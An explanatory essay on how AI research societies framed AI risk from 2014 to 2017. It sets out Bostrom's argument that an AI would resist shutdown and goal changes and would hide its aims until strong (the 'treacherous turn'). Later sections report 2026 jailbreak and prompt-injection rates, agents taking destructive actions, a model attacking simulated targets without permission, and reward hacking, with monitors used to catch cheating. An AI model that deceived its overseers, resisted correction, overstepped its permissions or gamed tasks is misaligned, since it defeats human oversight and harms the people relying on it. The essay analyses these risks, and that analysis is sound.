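# How AI research societies framed the risks of AI, 2014 to 2017

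## What set off the debate in 2014, and who spoke for AI researchers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to perceive, learn, reason and make decisions. People have speculated since at least the 1960s that such machines might one day surpass humans, and from 2000 onwards a few small institutes studied whether this could lead to human extinction. The subject stayed fairly obscure until 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger, warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk made headlines in Britain and the United States, and AI became a public worry.

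None of the three was an AI researcher. AI researchers had their own professional societies, and in January 2015 Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Eric Horvitz, a past president, responded with a different list of dangers: software errors, cyberattacks, and systems that follow instructions too literally.

### The research societies

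A research society is a membership organisation for people who work in one field. Its members pay dues and elect officers, and it runs conferences, publishes journals and names a few distinguished members as fellows. Conferences matter more in computing than in most sciences because computing researchers publish much of their best work at them, so a society that runs a major one has some influence over what counts as good AI research.

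AAAI was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It holds conferences and symposia and publishes a quarterly magazine. Its stated goals include promoting the "responsible use" of AI, improving public understanding of it, and guiding the people who plan and fund research. Those goals gave its leaders a reason to respond when the public became alarmed about AI. Each year AAAI also elects a small number of scientists as fellows for life.

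The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, covers the whole of computing. According to ACM's *About Governance*, its highest authority is a sixteen-member Council, and 37 special interest groups sit below it, each with its own officers and newsletter. The International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) runs a conference of the same name that began in 1969; it has trustees but no mass membership. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is much larger than any of these. Its members include engineers of many kinds, and it publishes journals and writes technical standards, such as the one behind Wi-Fi.

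### The existential-risk organisations

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but can never again shape their own fate would also count as an existential catastrophe.

By 2014 four organisations devoted to such risks came up regularly in discussions of AI. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He initially wanted to speed up AI, but then came to fear the technology, and the institute turned to making advanced AI safe. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn,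 a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. It concentrated on AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). Some tabloids nicknamed it the centre for Terminator studies. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others founded the newest organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in March 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI.

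Besides having a different subject, these bodies have staff and donors where a research society has a voting membership, and their founders created them because they already thought the danger deserved serious work. Their message is therefore likely to be fairly unified. A society of AI researchers includes people who agree with that message, people who think it absurd, and a great many who have never given it much thought.

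### From May to December 2014

The year's warnings began on 1 May with *Stephen Hawking*, an article in the British newspaper The Independent whose headline began with the name of its most famous author. His co-authors were Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both also physicists, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written a leading AI textbook and was the only AI specialist in the group. Prompted by the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, the four argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever.

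The four scientists sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. The nearest were weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, followed by economic upheaval as machines took over work. Further off, they saw machines that surpass people altogether, since no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. They drew on Irving Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. This conjecture is usually called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors at increasing speed. The scientists wrote that AI's impact depends in the short run on who controls it, and in the long run on "whether it can be controlled at all". Their long-run fear was loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system.

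They also complained that hardly anyone did serious research on these questions outside non-profit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. The newspaper accurately presented them as "a group of leading scientists", but Hawking, Tegmark and Russell also sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted a few days later, and Tegmark had just co-founded FLI. The biographical notes under the article mention neither connection. The article was therefore partly a case for work its authors had already joined, though that doesn't make the complaint wrong. It also doesn't mention that AAAI had convened its own panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–09.

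Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in July 2014. A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, may have brought the book to readers beyond philosophy when he recommended it on Twitter on 3 August. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced two of his messages. In one, Musk called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in the other he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Thousands of people passed the recommendation on, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, which also reported that Musk was investing in an AI company,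 Vicarious. The book was not yet out in the United States; ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) gave its US release date as 1 September.

Musk went further on 24 October, when he answered an audience question at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, he said of AI that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". Most people read a firmer version. The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) stated that AI is humanity's biggest existential threat, and Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had called for an international regulatory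 framework. Musk was more forceful when he compared AI developers to the man in the story with the pentagram and the holy water, who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned but is mistaken.

Hawking gave his best-known warning when the BBC asked him about his new communication system, which used a simple form of machine learning to suggest his next word. He replied that primitive AI had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December, also included a less gloomy view from Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected humans to stay in charge for "a decently long time", though he conceded that nobody could know whether a machine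 cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us. The report included no comment from any officer of a research society.

### Bostrom's argument

Hawking and Musk gave conclusions in a sentence or two. The reasoning is in Bostrom's work, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could have almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives such a machine reason to keep itself running, to protect its goal from change and to gather resources.
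3. Machine capability may rise very fast, through an intelligence explosion, and leave one system too strong for anyone to resist.
4. Good behaviour before that point proves little, because a system with the wrong goal has reason to behave well while it is weak.
5. Unless its makers get the goal right beforehand, then, a plausible default outcome is existential catastrophe, with no chance to correct the mistake.

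Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence and goals are independent, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine with any level of this skill could use it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi for ever, and Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with human values. He argues that even if there are moral truths which move every fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty grasps them. This is his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless, or that harming people is wrong. The answer seems sound, but the thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves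 open which ones engineers are likely to build.

The claim about shared sub-goals, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, does not assume that machines have a survival instinct. A machine is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. For the same reason, it should resist having its goal rewritten, which its makers would want to do if they discovered an error. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goal to make itself a more trustworthy partner. The danger to bystanders comes from the machine's use of resources and does not require it to hate anyone. According to the summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), humans either are made of resources or depend on resources that the machine could use for its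 own ends.

None of this is catastrophic if people can still step in, so the danger depends heavily on how fast AI systems gain capability and how powerful they become. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the argument with the premise that an early superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth under its control, including humans. If capability instead grew over decades, in many rival systems of similar strength, people would meet the early failures while they were still small and could repair them, much as engineers have repaired bridges and aircraft. Someone can therefore accept everything Bostrom says about goals and still reject his conclusion.

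Bostrom argues against relying on tests to show that an AI is safe, and his argument bears directly on how AI researchers later replied. In a passage from his book that appears in Manchester University's *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which AI spreads through transport, industry and the armed forces. A driverless truck crashes, a drone kills civilians, and experts call for better-engineered systems. Better engineering works, accidents fall as the machines get smarter, and everyone concludes that smarter means safer. Then a research group tests a far more general AI in a closed environment, finds it cooperative, and lets it out. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the system behaves well until it is strong enough to do without human approval, and then pursues its real goal.

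An AI need not plot from the start. He gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it does this in ordinary ways, by being helpful and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it hides the idea.

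The story is uncomfortable for engineers because it implies that a good safety record is much weaker evidence about the next system. It is also very hard to check, because a safe machine and a treacherous one would behave the same way in a test. People therefore end up judging the story by how plausible they found its premises to begin with.

### Who can speak for a society?

A research society takes a formal position when its governing body votes for one. At AAAI that body is the Executive Council, which under the current bylaws consists of four officers, twelve councillors elected by the members, and the chairs of six committees, who have no vote as chairs. A decision needs a majority of the councillors present at a meeting with a quorum; without a meeting, every councillor has to consent in writing. The bylaws also say that trying to influence legislation can't be a substantial part of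 the association's work, which may discourage it from making statements about regulation.

The president manages the association by chairing its council, supervising its affairs and signing its contracts. In a single vote, members choose who will serve two years as president-elect, two as president and two as past-president. They do not vote on the opinions a president publishes about AI risk.

Some statements fall in between, such as those of ACM's committee for public policy in the United States, known until 2018 as the US Public Policy Council. ACM's *Operating Procedures of the U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (2021) authorised it to take official positions that reflected its own views "but not necessarily those of ACM". Either a majority of the committee's secretariat or two thirds of a smaller executive group could adopt a position. The executive group had to take the vote if a decision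 was due within 72 hours. ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025) is stricter, requiring final approval from both the committee's executive and ACM's management.

Most of the documents in the debate over AI risk are articles and letters that officers signed as individuals, with their office given beside their names. The January 2015 statement by Dietterich and Horvitz is one example. Only the signatories have to agree on such a text, so it can appear quickly and be definite. The 2015 statement is good evidence of what two prominent and well-informed researchers thought, but much weaker evidence of what AAAI's members thought, because nobody had asked them.

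## What had AAAI already concluded before the public alarm?

Years before Hawking and Musk made headlines, AAAI had asked a group of leading researchers whether people might lose control of AI. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist. The panel thought this loss of control was unlikely. By January 2015 Horvitz had included the question in a hundred-year study, and Selman was reporting that many of his colleagues had changed their minds.

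### The panel and its brief

Horvitz felt that computer scientists should respond to the growing number of people who feared or longed for intelligent machines. Much of the talk was about the "singularity", a term that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised for the moment when humans create something smarter than themselves and everything starts to change very fast. The technologist Ray Kurzweil expected it to bring longer lives and great wealth. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared the appeal of such ideas to that of the Rapture, when some Christians believe the faithful will rise to heaven.

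Horvitz nevertheless gave the panel an open brief. AAAI asked it to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to address "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. The intended audience was mainly other AI researchers. Grosz and Stone (2018), who had both been on the panel, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz had wanted a "largely field-internal reflection".

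The panel had 25 members, including its chairs. Most were prominent AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Thomas Dietterich, who was AAAI's president by the time of the 2015 statement. MIRI and FHI already existed, but neither had anyone on the panel. The panel's conclusions are therefore good evidence of what accomplished AI researchers thought of the case for alarm when no one in the group argued for it professionally.

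The members conferred by phone and email from mid-2008, and nineteen of them met on the weekend of 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They first presented their results on 15 July, in an hour-long session at that year's IJCAI conference, according to the programme in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Horvitz and Selman summarised the findings that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

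### What the subgroups found

The panel divided its work among three subgroups, which covered shorter-term challenges, ethical and legal issues, and what the chairs called "pace, concerns, control". These topics don't correspond to the three risks that Dietterich and Horvitz named in 2015.

The subgroup on shorter-term challenges, chaired by Milind Tambe, wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy and on helping people and machines work together, which includes handing control smoothly from one to the other and getting machines to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. It also worried that criminals might someday use malware that collects information about a person from many sources over a long time, then secretly does something damaging. The panel knew of no such attack, but it recommended working on defences before one occurred.

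Some members were more concrete with journalists. *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a New Scientist article, reports that they imagined a smartphone virus that reads the owner's messages, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little help from the thieves behind it. Most of the researchers thought they could write such a virus, and Tom Mitchell, of Carnegie Mellon University, reasoned that organised criminals could therefore write one too.

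The subgroup on ethical and legal issues, under David Waltz, considered machines that make or advise on grave decisions, such as how to treat a patient or target a weapon. It asked who would be liable if such a machine caused harm that nobody had foreseen. It also discussed machines that appear to have feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a medical system that asked about symptoms and told a mother whose child had diarrhoea, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." The subgroup wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to join the work.

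The subgroup on pace, concerns and control, led by David McAllester, dealt with the subject that later worried Hawking and Musk. It complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many ordinary problems of putting AI to use. After reviewing earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, the experts were generally sceptical of such an explosion, of a coming singularity, and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

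### Why the panel was sceptical, and what it recommended

The interim report contains almost no argument for this scepticism, and Campbell gives the best account of the reasons. All the members agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. They accepted that a runaway chain of self-improving machines was possible in theory, but most doubted that it would happen in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," said Dietterich, who pointed out that most AI research aimed at systems that were very good at one narrow thing.

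This was a reasonable forecast for the next few years. It is a much weaker argument about the longer term, which was the panel's subject, because the projects of 2009 were poor evidence about those of 2029. Some members evidently thought human-level AI might be only about twenty years off. The argument also doesn't rebut Bostrom's later reasoning, which is about what a highly capable machine would do and doesn't depend on when it is built.

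The field's own history probably encouraged caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes the same attitude at a later meeting, also at Asilomar, in 2017. According to the essay, academics there disliked speculation about the future because AI researchers had earned a bad reputation by overpromising before the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. The writer was taken aback when a young woman at the meeting immediately asked when the intelligence explosion would happen, but was writing about the subject less than a decade later.

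The panel was also less united than the phrase "overall skepticism" suggests. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that reviewed the intelligence explosion, believed one would happen. Fortnow, a computer scientist who had talked to him, reported in the blog post *The Singularity* (2009) that McAllester thought computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, and could do so within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that an "AI chain reaction", his name for the intelligence explosion, would come later. Fortnow disagreed because he thought human reasoning was beyond any machine.

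This subgroup recommended research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to reduce surprises. Verifying a system here means establishing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it will stay within certain limits whatever happens to it. The subgroup also recommended outreach, suggesting that researchers tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and direct attention to the benefits of AI and to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

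The research recommendation makes sense whether or not an intelligence explosion is likely. The outreach is harder to defend, because it was early to assure the public that an intelligence explosion was improbable when some panelists still wanted work to define the term. They thought that defining it properly and distinguishing its possible forms would help researchers judge how likely and how dangerous each form was.

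Later critics have mostly remembered the panel's scepticism. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) cited the panel as an example of experts doubting the danger, and argued that misplaced doubt keeps funding away from safety research. The panel was sceptical, but his quotation from its interim report leaves out the next sentence, in which the chairs wrote that the panel still saw value in research on verification.

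### The comparison with 1975

In 1975 more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted certain experiments because they feared biological hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they admitted that they also liked the symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975, but they saw no further parallel. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, because they had only recently learnt to modify genes and had a moratorium in force. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and many of its researchers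 found the pace disappointing. According to some panelists, the sense of urgency came from people outside the field who had been reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which was soon to be released as a film.

This contrast depends mainly on speed. The chairs claimed that nothing was happening fast enough to require emergency measures, not that AI could never be as dangerous as a modified microbe. Faster progress would therefore undermine their comparison, and Selman reported such progress in 2015.

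The New York Times gave a more dramatic version. Its article opened with scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, and reported Horvitz's suggestion that some work might belong in a high-security laboratory. Fortnow thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction, but it also reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should engage the public early, before the two sides became entrenched as they had over genetically modified food.

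### The final report that never came

The panel almost certainly never issued a final report. The newspaper expected a report later in 2009, but the chairs' paper that August was an interim one, and they wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued". The 2012 reprint, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in a book about the singularity, repeats that sentence. In 2026 AAAI still offers only the interim report, the slides from July 2009 and a link to the newspaper article.

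Only a short summary by two people survives, with no vote and no record of who disagreed. The reprint came with replies from two outsiders. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the panel's report reflected the field's disappointment at having had no breakthrough. He warned that dismissing the prospect of human-level machines might be a huge historical mistake, and he mentioned deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons, as a promising new line of work. Vinge was friendlier, and especially agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome.

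Former panel members later described its findings rather differently. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, slides for the 2015 IJCAI conference, Grosz mentioned that AI researchers disagreed about loss of control. Horvitz (2016), in a work of the same title, listed "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the panel's findings, and a need to study the specification, robustness and control of behaviour. Robustness is a system's ability to behave acceptably under errors, attacks and situations its designers did not foresee. He also listed the "relevance of containment" and advice to be ready for a jump in machine learning abilities.

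Hindsight may explain some of this, especially the jump in machine learning, which is absent from the interim report. But McAllester disagreed with the majority in 2009, and Horvitz talked about high-security laboratories that summer. The interim report probably made the panel look more settled than it was.

### Horvitz's hundred-year study

The panel had raised more questions than it could answer in a year, so Horvitz proposed a hundred-year study. He approached Stanford University in early 2014, before Hawking's article in May and Bostrom's book in July, and the university agreed in June. Stanford launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, that December. A standing committee recruits a new panel roughly every five years, and the first of these panels reported in 2016.

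In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that set out the project, Horvitz (2014) suggested eighteen topics, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. One was "Loss of control of AI systems", under which he described the fear that superintelligences might stop acting as humans wish and threaten humanity, either through slow refinement or a fast singularity. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would make them less likely. The 2009 panel had wanted to tell people that they were improbable, but Horvitz treated this as an open question.

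He remained doubtful, though. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and a study could help by showing either that the feared outcomes were infeasible or how to prevent them. He also asked why people feared superintelligence, and whether premature or mistaken anxiety might slow or stop valuable research. He expected the harm from delays in adopting useful AI, in hospitals for example, to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about the technology, but he gave no estimate of either harm in the memo.

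The entry "Safety and autonomy" is the most practical link between the two halves of Horvitz's thinking. He wanted methods for keeping autonomous systems within safe limits, even in unfamiliar situations, and for making them request human help when needed. Engineers could do this work without first deciding whether superintelligence was coming. Horvitz noted that progress on it would also bear on worries about loss of control.

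### Selman in Puerto Rico

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people from the existential-risk organisations. Horvitz and Selman were on the scientific organising committee. According to the programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Selman spoke on 4 January in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk. At least four other members of the 2009 panel attended, including Dietterich.

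In his talk slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". The panel's members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had built many techniques for reasoning, search and planning that needed a description of the system's surroundings, but for decades nothing could supply one. Even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once machines could see and hear, all that older work became usable in the real world. Selman expected that combining perception, learning and planning would be a "game changer".

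Selman also pointed to deep learning. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data before they worked well. Few had predicted this, and many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime. He also listed data from large numbers of ordinary people, which taught machines how humans see the world, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. He did not know whether machines would acquire the common sense that people use to resolve ambiguous language. For example, a person who is told that a large ball crashed right through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam knows at once that "it" is the table.

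Selman offered no survey to support his "good fraction", and people who attend a conference on AI safety are likely to be worried about it already. But he had co-chaired the earlier panel, so he was unusually well placed to compare the mood of the two groups. His own views also kept changing. Ju (2015) reported in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* that later in 2015 Selman and his Cornell colleague Carla Gomes won a grant, funded by Musk, to study whether and when superintelligence might be possible. Some panelists had requested similar research in 2009. In 2017, Conn (2017) quoted Selman in *Bart Selman Interview* as "quite certain" that the risk from advanced AI was not zero.

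The mood had changed, but Selman found "no consensus on what should be done". He too contrasted AI with recombinant DNA, though no longer on the 2009 grounds of slow progress. The experiments of the 1970s had posed an immediate danger to researchers and the public, which physical containment and a ban on certain experiments had done much to reduce. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technologies, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy as much as weapons did. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems themselves. Some would be provable limits on behaviour, much as the panel had recommended in 2009, and others would be separate AI modules that monitor a system while it runs.

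## Which risks did AAAI's leaders name in 2015, and why did three become five?

Three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, AAAI held its first winter meeting, in Austin, Texas. During the meeting, on 26 January 2015, the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes ambitious computing research, published the opening of *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz (2015). They began with the AI that people already used in satellite navigation, phones, search engines and hospitals. They then briefly mentioned the previous year's warnings about "dystopian futures" in which superintelligent systems threaten humanity's survival, and said that new technologies naturally cause anxiety as well as excitement.

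The full statement named three risks: software errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, in which a system does what it was literally told instead of what the person meant. In October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published a second version of their statement as *Rise of Concerns about AI* in Communications of the ACM. It reused much of the January opening but listed five risks and discussed loss of control separately.

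### Software errors

Ordinary software contains bugs, and some bugs have killed people. In January Dietterich and Horvitz pointed out that increasingly complex AI was taking on high-stakes work in cars, surgical robots and weapons, and concluded that "we must redouble our efforts in software quality". In October they cited the software in autopilots and spacecraft as a model, because engineers test and validate it carefully. Irving Wladawsky-Berger quoted the January passage in a 2017 blog post.

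Machine learning makes this kind of checking harder. An engineer who writes an autopilot's rules can compare each rule with what it should do, but a learned system gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody has written down the rules it follows. The October article described guaranteeing the behaviour of such systems, and getting them to behave well in situations nobody had foreseen, as technical challenges. In a video that Communications of the ACM made to accompany the article, Dietterich gave the example of a system that recommends treatments and meets a patient with a new disease. He called preparing for such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge.

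Besides testing and verification, they proposed self-monitoring, in which one layer of the system checks the rest as it runs and intervenes or raises an alarm if its actions don't fit "the core intentions of the designer". Engineers were already trying this on robots. For example, an engineer might set a maximum speed near people, and the monitor would block any command that exceeded it. This is easier than proving in advance that a robot will never go too fast, since the monitor only has to check what is happening now. But somebody still has to state the designer's intentions correctly, which is the central difficulty in the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem.

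Dietterich seems to have thought software errors were the most serious of the three risks. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said in March (Stauth, 2015, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*). He wanted engineers to assume that the AI parts of a system would make mistakes, and to design the whole system to stay safe when they did.

In 2026 nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a large learned system, so testers estimate how often it fails. Monitoring has become common, though the monitor is now often another AI model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used one in its 2026 tests to check an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions for cheating. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code. AISI's researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms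 and compared its results with cases that people had identified. They warned that it might still miss some cheating, so their figures are minimum estimates.

Ordinary use also provides some evidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents have described in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them, or 17%, as destructive actions. It rated 121 incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and found no real damage in about 41%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job. Without a count of all the tasks that agents attempted, the collection can't give a failure rate. It does show that users run into the problem often, and that most of the incidents they report are easy to fix.

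### Cyberattacks

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in both versions that AI is as open to attack as any other software. In the January wording that Wladawsky-Berger quoted, they wanted much more confidence that AI could "survive large scale cyberattacks" before it controlled high-stakes decisions.

The October article described two forms of attack particular to AI. An attacker could tamper with a system's training data so that it learns the wrong lesson, or alter the preferences and trade-offs in its utility model, which records how much the system should value one outcome against another. In either case the program might run without error and still do harm. The article suggested using machine learning to recognise malware, and extending the self-monitoring it had proposed for bugs, since a system that starts behaving abnormally may be under attack.

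Dietterich also worried about criminals who use AI to attack computers. Nine months before the statement, when he spoke to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, he thought malware that mutates over time was feasible, though it had not yet appeared. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) also mentions bots that spread false rumours to move share prices. In March 2015 he counted AI-assisted attacks among the most imminent threats, according to Stauth.

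Attackers in 2026 can target a model just by writing to it, without access to its training data or preferences. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a prompt injection is a command hidden in material the model will read, such as a web page. The security company Gray Swan pays members of the public to try such attacks. In its competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

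A 0.3% success rate is low for a single attempt, but attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and most competitors never succeeded; only 1,179 did. Even so, these systems warrant far less confidence than Dietterich and Horvitz demanded in January 2015.

An AI system can now also start an attack that nobody asked for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model, told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, attacked simulated targets without permission. It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the tests measured the model's own tendencies and may overstate what customers would see.

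### The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem

In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, and it keeps going until the house floods. In the October article's modern version, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. Dietterich and Horvitz asked whether the car would drive at 125 mph and put pedestrians and other drivers at risk.

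A car whose only objective is to minimize travel time would drive to the airport at 125 mph. If the airport is 25 miles away, the trip takes 30 minutes at 50 mph but only 12 at 125 mph. The car has the wrong objective, even though it has no bug and nobody has hacked it.

The obvious repair is to add a penalty for danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash at 50 mph, and that this chance rises with the fourth power of speed. At 125 mph it is then about 39 in a million. The designer also has to choose a weight, *w*: how many minutes of delay the car should accept to avoid each one-in-a-million chance of a crash. The car picks the speed *v*, in miles per hour, with the lowest total cost:

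cost in minutes = 1500/*v* + *w* × (*v*/50)⁴

The first term is the travel time and the second is the penalty. Driving at 125 mph instead of 50 mph saves 18 minutes and adds about 38 one-in-a-million chances of a crash. Of these two speeds, 50 mph is therefore the better choice when *w* exceeds 18/38 of a minute, or about 28 seconds.

A real car can choose any speed, however, and a weight just above 28 seconds is then much too small:

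| Weight on danger (*w*) | Cost at 50 mph | Cost at 86 mph | Cost at 125 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 17.4 | **12.0** |
| 6 seconds | 30.1 | 18.3 | **15.9** |
| 30 seconds | 30.5 | **21.8** | 31.5 |
| 7.5 minutes | **37.5** | 83.1 | 305.0 |

A weight of 30 seconds rules out 125 mph, which might reassure the car's designer, but the car then drives at 86 mph. The weight has to be fifteen times as large, 7.5 minutes, before 50 mph is the best speed.

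To set the penalty correctly, the designer must know how danger changes with speed on each road and in all weather. If rain and darkness make a crash ten times as likely at every speed, the best speed falls to about 32 mph, but a car that still uses the dry-road figures will drive at 50 mph. The designer must also know how much delay people would accept for safety, including pedestrians, who never gave the car an instruction. And the designer must think to include danger, because anything missing from the objective has a weight of zero. An attacker could do a lot of damage by changing the penalty.

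Dietterich and Horvitz wanted systems to work out what people intend, and to consider whether most people would find the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable", rather than rely on better penalties. In both versions they also wrote that systems must know when to stop and "ask for directions". A car that followed this advice would treat the weight as uncertain and estimate it from what people do and what they object to. It would drive without asking if every plausible weight led to roughly the same speed, but would ask if the passenger might be in labour.

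This is a better approach than guessing one number in advance, but it needs a machine that can judge well what people consider reasonable, and no machine could in 2015. Today's language models would easily identify what is wrong with driving to the airport at 125 mph, so the more important question is whether they act on such judgments.

### How often agents cheat in 2026

Reward hacking is the closest measurable problem to the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. It occurs when an agent completes a task or earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

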